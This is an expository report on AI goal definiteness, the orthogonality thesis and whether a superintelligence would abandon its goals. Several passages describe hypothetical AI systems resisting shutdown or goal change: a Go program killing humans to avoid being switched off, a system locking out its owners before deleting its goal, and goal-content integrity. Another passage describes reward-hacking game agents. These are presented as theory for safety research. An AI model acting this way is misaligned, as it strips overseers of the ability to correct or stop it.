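# Would a superintelligent AI have definite goals, vague goals or none, and which would win in competition?

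## What it means for a goal to be more or less definite

An AI system's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Final goals differ in content and in how definite they are, that is, in how many pairs of possible futures they rank. The goal of computing as many digits of pi as possible ranks almost any two futures by which one contains more digits. The goal of making the world a good place gives no clear ranking for many pairs. A pocket calculator plausibly has no final goal. It is an open question where on this scale a superintelligence would fall, and whether competition among AI systems would favour one part of the scale.

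A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect well beyond human abilities in virtually every field, which is roughly the typical sense of the word given in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, under an executive order that the White House announced in September (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

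### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps reach another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people make because it is useful, not because they love making it. The instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these help with almost any final goal. The usual examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and gaining resources.

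Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has an exact vocabulary for comparing outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from one relation, A ⪯ B, which means that the agent finds B at least as good as A. If A ⪯ B holds and B ⪯ A does not, the agent prefers B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, meaning it finds the two equally good. If neither holds, there is a gap, meaning the agent has no view on how the two compare. Preferences are complete when they have no gaps, and transitive when A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C together imply A ⪯ C.

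A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so any two outcomes can be compared. For a finite set of outcomes, a utility function that matches the agent's preferences exists exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. Only then can the agent rank all the outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed but no cycles or pairs it can't compare.

Choosing under uncertainty requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. Suppose a cautious action leads with equal chances to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and a bold one to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The cautious action has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers show only the order, the best outcome could just as well be numbered 10, and the bold action would then average 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an idea of Frank Ramsey's, derived the spacing between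 the numbers from preferences over gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This probability-weighted average is the gamble's expected utility. A maximizer is a system that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility under a complete utility function.

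### Goal definiteness

A final goal is definite to the extent that it settles which of two outcomes is better, across all the situations the system might meet. One goal is more definite than another if it settles every comparison the other settles, and some others. An exact tie counts as settled, because the goal ranks the two outcomes as equally good. A comparison is unsettled only if the goal doesn't rank the outcomes at all.

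An agent that prefers neither of two options may judge them equally good (a tie) or be unable to rank them (a gap), and slightly improving one option can show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that an agent should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone who judged these outcomes exactly equal would choose literacy if each new reader also got a free book, because transitivity implies that anything better than one of two tied options is better than the other. Someone who still couldn't say which was better would have a gap.

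Choices alone don't show whether an agent's preferences are complete, since an agent that must choose will choose something. If "preference" means only what an agent picks, completeness holds automatically. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which allows for gaps. The data that developers use to fit AI systems to human values have the same problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people providing these data must generally pick one of two alternatives and can't answer that the two don't compare.

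A utility function that gives every outcome the same number is complete in the formal sense, but it can't guide a system's choices because every action maximizes it equally well. This report therefore places a system with such a function at the bottom of the scale, with systems that have no final goal and prefer no outcome to another.

### Four properties that are easy to mistake for definiteness

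A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a simple, narrow and definite goal, insofar as a thermostat can have a goal. The closer the room is to 20 degrees, the better the outcome, and two outcomes equally far from 20 degrees are equally good. A person's wish to live well is broad and indefinite. It does not settle whether a quiet life among close friends is better than a restless one full of discoveries.

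Coherence is how consistently one set of goals explains what a system does. A tired chess player can have a definite goal and still play incoherently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured something close to coherence in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran language models many times on the same question and split the error into squared bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which differs between runs. Their "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when the error is all bias and 1 when it is all variance. Bias can only be measured against a known target, which the experimenters supplied. The ratio therefore describes how consistently a model misses that target, and the model's own goal, if it has one, could be definite or vague at any value of the ratio.

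A system can also behave coherently without having a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe programs that play identically. One searches for the best move under the rules, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. The table contains no information about which results are better, so it offers no guidance once the game changes. How definite a goal is depends on the guidance it gives in unfamiliar situations as much as in familiar ones.

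The shorter a goal's full description, the simpler the goal. Bostrom observes that an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Simple goals like this are often definite too, which may be why people confuse simplicity with definiteness. But the decathlon's scoring rules are complicated, with a separate formula for each of ten events, and still definite enough to rank any two performances. A goal can also be short and vague, like "Be kind", which leaves a great deal open.

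A goal's scope is how much of the world and the future it concerns. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a player who cares most about winning the current timed chess game, and so has no reason to spend the time building up resources. A definite goal can be narrow in scope, like this one, or vast, like computing digits of pi forever.

In one kind of case, a goal's limited scope also makes it less definite. In the discussion beneath *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo describes wanting to put a cup on a table. If this turned out to require solving world peace, a normal person would drop the matter. Nor would most people order ten coffees to be slightly surer of getting one. Ngo suggests that such goals are defined only within ordinary circumstances, and that an AI's goals might be too. Unlike the chess player's goal, which treats all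 of next year's outcomes as ties, the cup goal has a gap, because it doesn't rank outcomes at all once circumstances become strange enough.

A goal's stability is how long it lasts, which is separate from how definite it is. A quarterly sales target is exact but expires in three months, while the wish to live well can stay vague for a lifetime. Current AI agents can lose track of even clear instructions. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists goal drift, distraction and accumulated error as continuing weaknesses over long interactions. Tests of "purpose" often measure stability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores purpose separately from coherence. Its lowest level is a purely reactive system with no representation of a goal. But the purpose score measures whether a goal survives ambiguity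 and attempts at redirection, so a system that held firmly to a vague goal could score well.

A system may treat some of its comparisons as provisional, to be corrected by better information or further thought about what it values. This openness to revision is part of its current goal and makes that goal less definite, whereas drift only replaces one goal with another.

### From thermostat to utility maximizer

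Grace describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat to a utility maximizer. The thermostat is followed by one with a better algorithm, then by one that also controls the windows. A system much further along takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It upgrades the house, buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire. Grace calls the machines between the two ends "pseudo-agents", which push towards particular goals without being maximizers.

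No real system reaches the top of this spectrum, because finding the action with the highest expected utility takes more computation than any physical system can perform. Everything goal-directed that exists, including people, is therefore a pseudo-agent. Grace also describes "weak pseudo-agents", which raise the chance of some outcome while acting even less like maximizers than humans do. One could build such a machine from a huge number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably for years, but it would not discover strange new ways to tidy, and nothing would push it to become more coherent unless some reflex happened to lead it to change itself.

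Systems further along Grace's spectrum consider a wider range of means and use them more persistently, but their goals need not be more definite. The target of 68 degrees is the same, and equally definite, from the thermostat to the mining empire. Grace allows that the spectrum may have more than one dimension, and Ngo splits agency into six traits, with scale and coherence on separate spectrums. A maximizer, at the top of Grace's spectrum, does need a fully definite goal, because it needs a complete utility function. But a system can have a complete goal and still be bad at finding the actions that serve it.

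It is hard to place a real system on either scale. Ngo notes that almost any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Imagined systems avoid this problem because their goals can be stipulated.

### Three AI systems in the shipping business

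Suppose three equally intelligent AI systems each run a container shipping company. They quote prices, plan routes, hire crews and order new ships. On an ordinary day, an observer could hardly tell the companies apart.

Relay has no final goal. The owners send instructions, Relay works out an excellent plan, and the orders go out. It follows instructions the way a calculator does sums, without preferring a world in which it has followed them. If the owners stop sending instructions, Relay finishes what it was told to do and stops. It doesn't object to the company going bankrupt or to being deleted.

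Steward is in the middle range, where goals guide conduct but leave many comparisons undecided or open to revision. Its final goal is to run a good shipping line that treats customers and crews well. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), such a goal is commonly represented as a set of utility functions instead of a single one. One option is then better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose Steward gives customers a weight between 30 and 70 percent and crews the rest, with no more exact figure. Cheaper freight scores 10 for customers and 2 for crews, while longer shore leave scores 4 and 9. With a 30 percent weight on customers, leave scores higher, by 7.5 to 4.4. At 70 percent, freight scores higher, by 7.6 to 5.5, so the goal does not determine which option is better. It still decides some choices, since a plan that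 scored 10 and 9 would beat both options at every weight. Fixing the weight at exactly 50 percent would also decide between freight and leave, with leave ahead by 6.5 to 6.

Hibbard (2014) observes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no way to decide between two actions. Steward therefore needs another rule for these cases, such as keeping to existing practice or asking the owners. Humans are in a similar position. Bales, Cohen and Handfield write in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life.

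Ledger has a complete ranking. Its utility function is the number of tonne-kilometres of cargo that its ships carry over the next thousand years, and it chooses among gambles by the expected total. Crews matter to Ledger only as far as they affect that number. The function covers even situations that no shipping manager considers. In a world without customers, for example, it still ranks ships hauling gravel in circles above idle ones. The thousand-year horizon gives Ledger a broad scope, but a version that counted only this year's cargo would be just as definite. Ledger is also not a true maximizer, for Grace's reason. It knows which outcomes are better but can only estimate which actions lead to them.

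### Possibility, reasoning and competition

We can ask whether a superintelligence could be like Relay, Steward or Ledger at all. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis addresses this kind of question. It claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, but leaves open how likely any combination is.

Another question is whether a system's own reasoning would lead it to make its goals more or less definite. Steward might examine the gaps in its goals and decide to close them. Ledger might come to see tonne-kilometres as pointless and end up like Relay. Or each might find good reason to stay as it is.

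Which goals competition would preserve is a separate question. Selection is any process in which some variants persist or multiply more than others because of their traits. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it persists, multiplies or gains resources in a given environment. Selection can work without any system changing its goals. If Ledger's company earns more and buys up the others' ships, most of the world's cargo will move under a complete ranking even though Steward never saw a reason to adopt one. Even if almost every system reasoned its way to having no goals, the few exceptions could end up with the whole fleet.

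Grace lists three forces that might make AI systems goal-directed. Two of them, economic demand and machine-learning training, act from outside by favouring some systems over others. The third comes from the system itself. According to coherence arguments, a partly goal-directed system has reason to make itself more goal-directed. Grace adds that the forces may not all favour the same property, because "goal-directed" is vague and may mean something different in each argument.

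## Whether intelligence is compatible with any final goal, or with none

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, whatever the end is worth. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the thesis requires only that such a man could still be an excellent planner.

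The words "more or less" cover several exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A system has a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions, and making that connection may take some intelligence. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility, so people who knew how to build a superintelligence might still find it hard to give it the goal they chose.

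David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he is right, a system can learn any number of facts without gaining a new final goal. The orthogonality thesis can draw on Hume but doesn't depend on him, because even if beliefs could motivate action by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might outweigh them. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) infers from Hume that an AI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and will not conclude that they are pointless. This goes beyond the thesis, which allows for minds that abandon their goals.

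### The weak and strong forms

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. According to the weak form, for any goal that an agent could work out how to pursue, some possible agent pursues it. It doesn't cover goals like making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. According to the strong form, such an agent need be no more complicated, twisted or inefficient than the goal itself requires.

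Yudkowsky argues for the strong form by supposing that aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip it made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat and do scientific research where it helped. How many paperclips a plan would yield and which plan would yield the most are questions of fact. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, so it could answer them at least as well as people could. The strong form would fail if wanting paperclips required a mental defect that also made the agent worse at thinking, such as an inability to notice that paperclips are pointless.

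Both versions require only one suitable design for each goal, so they can be true even if many designs are compatible with only some goals. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that maximizes a signal from its senses, would be hard to adapt to a goal that depends on how many diamonds exist in the world.

Authors use the labels "weak" and "strong" differently. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines the strong form as the claim that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any given environment, and the weak form as the claim that each pairing is compatible in some environment. Below, "weak" and "strong" have Yudkowsky's meanings.

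### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives the most detailed defence of the thesis. It leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. Armstrong argues first that highly intelligent agents with any of the remaining goals can exist in theory, then that people could build human-level AIs with an extremely broad range of these goals, and finally that the same holds for superintelligences.

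The first step relies on AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that maximizes whatever reward signal its designer supplies. No computer could run AIXI, and computable versions of it need enormous resources. Armstrong therefore imagines asking an agent of this kind, with some goal G, to design an AI that could run in the real world and would pursue G. If the design succeeds, an intelligent real-world system with goal G is possible, even though the agent that designed it isn't. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible must also hold that a rich and highly motivated society would fail to design one, even given a million years.

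For human-level AI, Armstrong begins with the goals that people already have, from those of saints to those of serial killers. An AI modelled on a person could have any goal that person has had. Builders could then extend the range by using threats, since a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one system, where a simple module measures progress towards a goal G and punishes the rest of the system when there is none. The victim module's own goal is still only survival, though, so this design gives G to the system as a whole but not to the part that does the thinking.

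The process of building a superintelligence might favour some goals over others. Armstrong distinguishes convergence, where every superintelligence that humans design ends up with one of a few goals, from incompleteness, where large categories of goals are out of reach. If convergence were true, every builder who tried to prevent it would fail, even those who saw it coming. It would also be impossible to build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, because a human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose accordingly. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G.

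The first step of the argument is the most secure, because the formulas for agents like AIXI leave the goal to be filled in. Armstrong says that the case for systems people could build falls short of proof. He also says it works less well against the claim that some goals are impossible for a superintelligence than against the claim that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals.

### Are intelligence and goals correlated in practice?

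In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel grants that the orthogonality thesis may be true but doubts that it matters. He proposes instead the Interdependency Thesis, which says that intelligence and final goals are closely linked in the actual world, and that different levels of intelligence go with different probability distributions over goals. He thinks a superintelligence is very unlikely to want to tile the cosmos with Mickey Mice, and that one built to calculate pi and connected to the real world would probably end up pursuing something less idiotic.

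Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked why a system would judge its own final goal stupid and replace it, when keeping the goal is usually the best way to achieve it. Goertzel answered that "optimizing" may not be a useful description of what a superintelligence does. He said a dog might similarly think of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but incomplete.

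The two theses are compatible, since intelligence and goals can be correlated while unusual combinations remain possible. Goertzel's thesis is a forecast, and Goertzel said that the intuitions on both sides of the exchange were much stronger than the arguments. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a reason for the forecast, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and its intelligence is never free of values.

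In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Developers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare. Some systems trained on video games have found loopholes that let them collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, and they are superhumanly good at it. This is evidence that skill and goals can vary separately, if the reward function determines the system's goal. Dung leaves open whether equally varied rewards could teach the wide range of real-world abilities that a superintelligence would have. If only some rewards could, intelligence would limit which goals a system could have.

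### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the orthogonality thesis is used in the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think the first premise requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reconsider one's goals. They think the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach given goals. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

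Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may realise that it is better to lose this battle and win the war. They also imagine a superintelligent Go program. It supposedly works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

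Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but it would have to judge the alternatives by its current goal. A paperclip maximizer that considers preserving ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each goal leads to, and will almost always keep the one it has. As for the Go program, being able to consider a proposition is different from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept the false proposition that the moon is made of green cheese. The proposition "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is also false if "better" means "winning more games of Go".

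In Häggström's main exception, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer. It offers the maximizer a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it rewrites its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip within reach if it refuses. The maximizer agrees because giving up its goal produces more paperclips.

Häggström concedes that this defence partly assumes its conclusion, that stable goals of this kind are possible. They might be impossible if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three hold. Dung adds that a system might write excellent ethics papers without being motivated to act on them. Some philosophers would deny that it was making genuine moral judgements, but this would not change its behaviour.

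The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximizer couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a maximizer that did so would have had a different goal all along, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. But the orthogonality thesis permits that vaguer goal too, and allows for a superintelligence like Steward, which treats its goals as open to revision, as readily as one like Ledger. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps the thesis in a different way, by classing the questioning of goals as wisdom rather than intelligence.

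### Goals that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis challenges the assumption that an agent's goals and beliefs are separate parts. It holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading every agent to the same ones. This puts it between the orthogonality thesis and the view that goals converge as intelligence grows, which Taylor traces to the philosopher Nick Land.

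One reason is that people often change their values when they reflect on them and notice symmetries or inconsistencies. For example, someone who learns that two arrangements of matter are physically identical may stop preferring one to the other. This change is hard to describe as using new information to pursue a fixed goal.

Another reason comes from logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a betting market among programs. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, its probability can settle at different values, but it still shifts over time to fit the probabilities of other statements. If a designer added symbols that stood for the value of outcomes, the system's judgments about value would shift in the same way, and no separate part of the system would hold the goal constant.

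Two systems can also have different beliefs and different goals yet make the same choices. Suppose Ledger puts the chance of a storm at one in two. The northern route is worth 2 in a storm and 10 in calm weather, and the southern route is worth 6 and 5. The averages are 6 for north and 5.5 for south, so Ledger sends the ship north. Another system puts the chance of a storm at two in three but cares half as much about whatever happens in one. Its averages are 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4 for north and 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 5 = 3.67 for south. Both are two-thirds of Ledger's, so the two systems make the same choice here and in any similar case. If their behaviour can't show how much of a choice is due to belief and how much to preference, a thesis about preferences alone is open to doubt.

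Taylor also argues that limited minds can't behave much like utility maximizers, while very intelligent ones may come closer. If so, how definite a mind's goal is would be related to its intelligence. As a system's concepts change, a goal stated in the old ones may no longer have a clear meaning.

On the other side, Yudkowsky notes that the mathematical descriptions of agents that can reason about and rewrite themselves allow any utility function. But as of early 2017, the best of these needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements considered, and Taylor's point is about agents with limited computing power. Taylor doesn't offer rigorous proofs or a measure of how oblique the relation is. The arguments weaken the strong form more, because some pairings of goal and intelligence may be awkward and need extra machinery. They give little reason to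 think that most pairings are impossible.

Thinking systems may also settle on one of a moderate number of goals. Häggström, who credits Armstrong with the idea, describes an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it reaches a resting point. Almost every goal is a resting point if orthogonality holds, but only one is if there is a morality that compels all intelligent agents.

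### A constant utility function

It is unclear whether "any final goal" in the thesis includes having no goal. Armstrong assumes that the agent has goals. Others apply the idea more widely. Steven Pinker writes in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* uses the word "orthogonal" for the claim that a system can reason and plan well without autonomous goals. Müller and Cannon treat it as an open question whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether.

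For a maximizer, the formal counterpart of having no goal is a utility function u that gives every outcome the same number, c. An action with uncertain results is a lottery in the sense of the textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility*, that is, a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. If p(o|a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) × c = c × Σ p(o|a) = c.

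So a system that sits idle, one that pulls levers at random and one that builds ten thousand ships all maximize u perfectly. What such a system does depends on how its program breaks ties. If it always takes the first option on a list, its behavior may look orderly because of how the list is arranged. The same prediction and search machinery can run with this function as with any other, so in this formal sense the thesis extends to purposelessness. But the system's intelligence would make no difference to what it did, and it would have no instrumental reason to preserve itself or even to think.

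### Adding a small preference

Now add any preference v, multiplied by a number ε that can be as small as one likes but is greater than zero, so that u = c + εv. If EV(a) is the expected value of v after action a, then EU(a) = c + ε × EV(a). The difference between two actions is

EU(a) − EU(b) = ε × (EV(a) − EV(b)).

The constant c cancels out, and multiplying by a positive number can't reverse the order, so a perfect maximizer of u ranks all actions as if it had v alone. Suppose c is a million, ε is a billionth and v is Ledger's count of tonne-kilometres. This system would send the same ships along the same routes as Ledger. The size of ε would matter only if the system also had another preference that conflicted with v. Otherwise, a maximizer can't be almost purposeless in its behaviour, because unless it has no preference at all, it pursues even a faint one without restraint.

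A similar cancellation appears in ethics. Ross (2006) argues in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* that in deciding how to act we should set aside theories on which no action is better than another, however probable they are. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that every action has the same value c, and a 1 percent chance that another theory, v, is correct. The expected value of an action a is then 0.99c + 0.01 × EV(a), where EV(a) is its expected value under v. The first term is the same for every action, so the ranking matches v's. This works only if the first theory makes all actions equal in value, because if it makes them impossible to compare, c doesn't exist and the sum can't be calculated.

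The calculation also doesn't give a goal to a system that has none. A system with constant utility gains no utility from acting on the correct view of value, so a suspicion that v is correct gives it no reason to do anything. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), quoted in *Real meaning of life has been found*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with a blank goal system could reason its way to a goal, but later gave up this view.

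### When acting has a cost

An action's downsides change the result only if v doesn't already include them. Suppose a week of planning would raise the expected value of v by 1,000, but the computing would separately reduce utility by 1 unit. The system will plan only if ε × 1,000 is greater than 1, so it plans at ε = 0.01 and does nothing at ε = 0.0001. Now suppose the only downside is that the computers use fuel that ships could have burned, which lowers v by 10. The net gain is then ε × 990, which is positive however small ε is, so the system plans.

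An electricity bill will not restrain a maximizer with a faint goal unless the system also prefers to save effort or electricity, or paying the bill leaves it with less of something it already wants. Even then, the system could look purposeless for years and start to act as it grew more capable. If it became able to gain 1,000,000 from the same week of planning, the version with ε = 0.0001 would gain 100 units of utility and lose 1.

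An agent can have reason to make its goal less definite when doing so saves resources that count in v. Bostrom points out that an agent has an instrumental reason to delete part of its utility function if storing and processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. Ledger, for example, could carry slightly more cargo if it deleted its ranking of gravel ships in a world without customers.

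### Does intelligence require wanting something?

Armstrong offers an informal test on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A pocket calculator does difficult arithmetic but fails this test. It gives the right answer for whatever keys someone presses, but it does nothing to recharge its battery or correct a mistyped number. So not every kind of competence requires wanting something. The example shows less about whether general intelligence does, because a calculator doesn't have general intelligence.

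A question-answering system such as Armstrong's oracle is a harder case, because it must model the world and decide which calculations are worth running. Whether it has accuracy as a goal depends on its design. Suppose the owners of a shipping company ask for a forecast of next month's freight prices. One system computes its best estimate and prints it. Another searches for a forecast that will come true once printed, and may print a number that starts a panic if panics are easy to predict. The second system's goal is a world in which its answers are right, while the first could know just as much without having that goal.

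How a system is trained may affect whether it has goals. Dung mentions a claim that systems trained purely by supervised learning, in which they learn to reproduce the correct answers to examples, can't have goals. But commercial language models also go through reinforcement learning, so the claim wouldn't apply to them even if it were true.

The planner comes closest to intelligence in Bostrom's sense. It takes any goal as input, searches for the best way to achieve it and prints the plan. It must rank outcomes as it searches, so intelligent planning does require a criterion of success. But the user supplies that criterion and can later replace it with the opposite one without the planner resisting. A plan for winning at Go might include the step "prevent anyone from turning off the machine", and the planner could print that step without preferring that anyone carry it out.

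A defender of the claim could reply that the planner's final goal is to produce good plans. If so, we should expect it to try to obtain more memory, attract easier requests and keep itself running, whatever goal the user had entered. A planner that only runs its search when asked would do none of this. Relay combines a planner of this kind with a company.

These cases suggest that even very general problem-solving needs a standard for comparing results but not a final goal. They don't show that people could train a superintelligent planner without also giving it goals. Even a planner without goals might not stay harmless, because anyone could connect it to a program that uses its plans to pursue one fixed goal. By Armstrong's reasoning about oracles, the combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal.

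### Possibility and probability

*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a passage in which Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables". In the statistical sense, this would mean that knowing an AI's intelligence gives no information about its final goals, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply. Bostrom himself remarks that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, and this is a reason to expect some goals more than others. The more careful summary in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that great intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, is compatible with one goal being 99 percent likely.

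The thesis would remain true even if every superintelligence ever built turned out to be like Steward, so evidence about which goals are likely has to come from elsewhere. Bostrom suggests looking at what the designers want and how skilled they are, and at the motives an AI might inherit if its builders copied a human mind. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from particular teams, whose methods will probably aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that strange goals are logically possible but bases its forecast on competition.

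## Arguments that a superintelligence would give up its purposes

A superintelligence might learn that someone else chose its goal, that it can reward itself without doing any work, or that the thing its goal refers to doesn't exist. Each discovery is the basis of an argument that it would end up with no final goal, like Relay. The orthogonality thesis allows this outcome but doesn't make it likely, so each argument depends on its own premises.

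### What "attracted to purposelessness" could mean

A system that is literally attracted to purposelessness prefers futures in which it has no goal. That preference is itself a goal, and it could make the system very active. Suppose a system wants to spend as much of the next thousand years as possible without a goal. If it deleted its goal today, its owners could install a new one tomorrow. So before deleting its goal, it has reason to make itself impossible to reprogram, perhaps by locking its owners out.

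In another sense, the bottom of a bowl attracts a ball, which ends up there wherever in the bowl it starts. Purposelessness could be an attractor of this kind if the changes a system goes through as it learns and rewrites itself tended to remove its goals and rarely restored them. The system might never prefer having no goal, just as people who forget a language usually never wanted to.

Evidence about what a superintelligence wants bears on the literal claim that it would give up its purposes. Whether it would end up without a goal depends on the process that changes its goals, which its wants may or may not control.

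### Reflection on where the goal came from

The argument from reflection has four premises:

1. A superintelligence will understand that its final goal came from its builders or its training.
2. It will look for a reason to have this goal and find none.
3. It will drop any goal that it finds no reason to have.
4. It will find no reason to adopt another goal instead.

The premise about self-understanding is the easiest to accept, since how a system came to exist is an ordinary question of fact. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) expects an AI that improves its model of the world to model itself too, and compares its position to that of people who understand evolution. Natural selection favoured desires, such as those for sex and sweet food, that usually led people to leave more descendants, but people now use contraceptives and drink diet soda. Tegmark suggests that an AI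 might find the goal of protecting human values as banal as people find compulsive reproduction.

People who use contraceptives still want sex, company and comfort, even when they know where these desires came from. They disregard the result that selection favoured, which most of them never wanted for its own sake. This comparison suggests that an AI in the same position would disregard what its builders intended but would still have purposes, because it would go on pursuing whatever its training had actually taught it to want.

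Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. People sometimes do something similar when they give up a political cause to devote themselves to their families. Totschnig accepts that this sometimes happens because human minds are messy and never had a settled final goal, but thinks that people also change direction because they have changed their view of where value comes from.

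But Totschnig expects the AI to revise its goal rather than end up with none. Philosophers have traced values to the objective world, to reason, to evolution and to the individual's own will. Totschnig argues that on each of these accounts, a general AI would find values and change its original goal to fit them. It would end up without a goal only if there were no values to find and it refused to act without them. The account based on the individual's will might also give the AI a reason to keep its original goal, because if wanting something can make it valuable, a system that wants paperclips may need no further reason to make them.

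A defender of fixed goals can also reply, as Häggström did to Lindenfors, that an AI that drops a goal for something worthier had a deeper goal all along. We can then ask whether anything would lead it to drop that deeper goal.

### Goal-content integrity

The usual objection to the premise that a system drops unjustified goals is that the system would judge a change of goal by the goal it already has. Totschnig calls this the finality argument. Häggström's paperclip maximizer reasons this way and finds that the change would be a loss. Bostrom calls the instrumental goal of keeping one's final goals unchanged "goal-content integrity."

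Suppose Ledger forecasts that it will carry 5,000 trillion tonne-kilometres of cargo if it keeps its goal and 50 trillion if it drops the goal. It then learns that its builders chose tonne-kilometres in a hurry, because the figure was already in their spreadsheets. This changes neither forecast, so Ledger keeps the goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a passage quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem*. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people killed and can predict what he would do after taking it. Gallow finds some support for this in decision theory, arguing in *Instrumental Convergence?* that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires even if they are picked at random.

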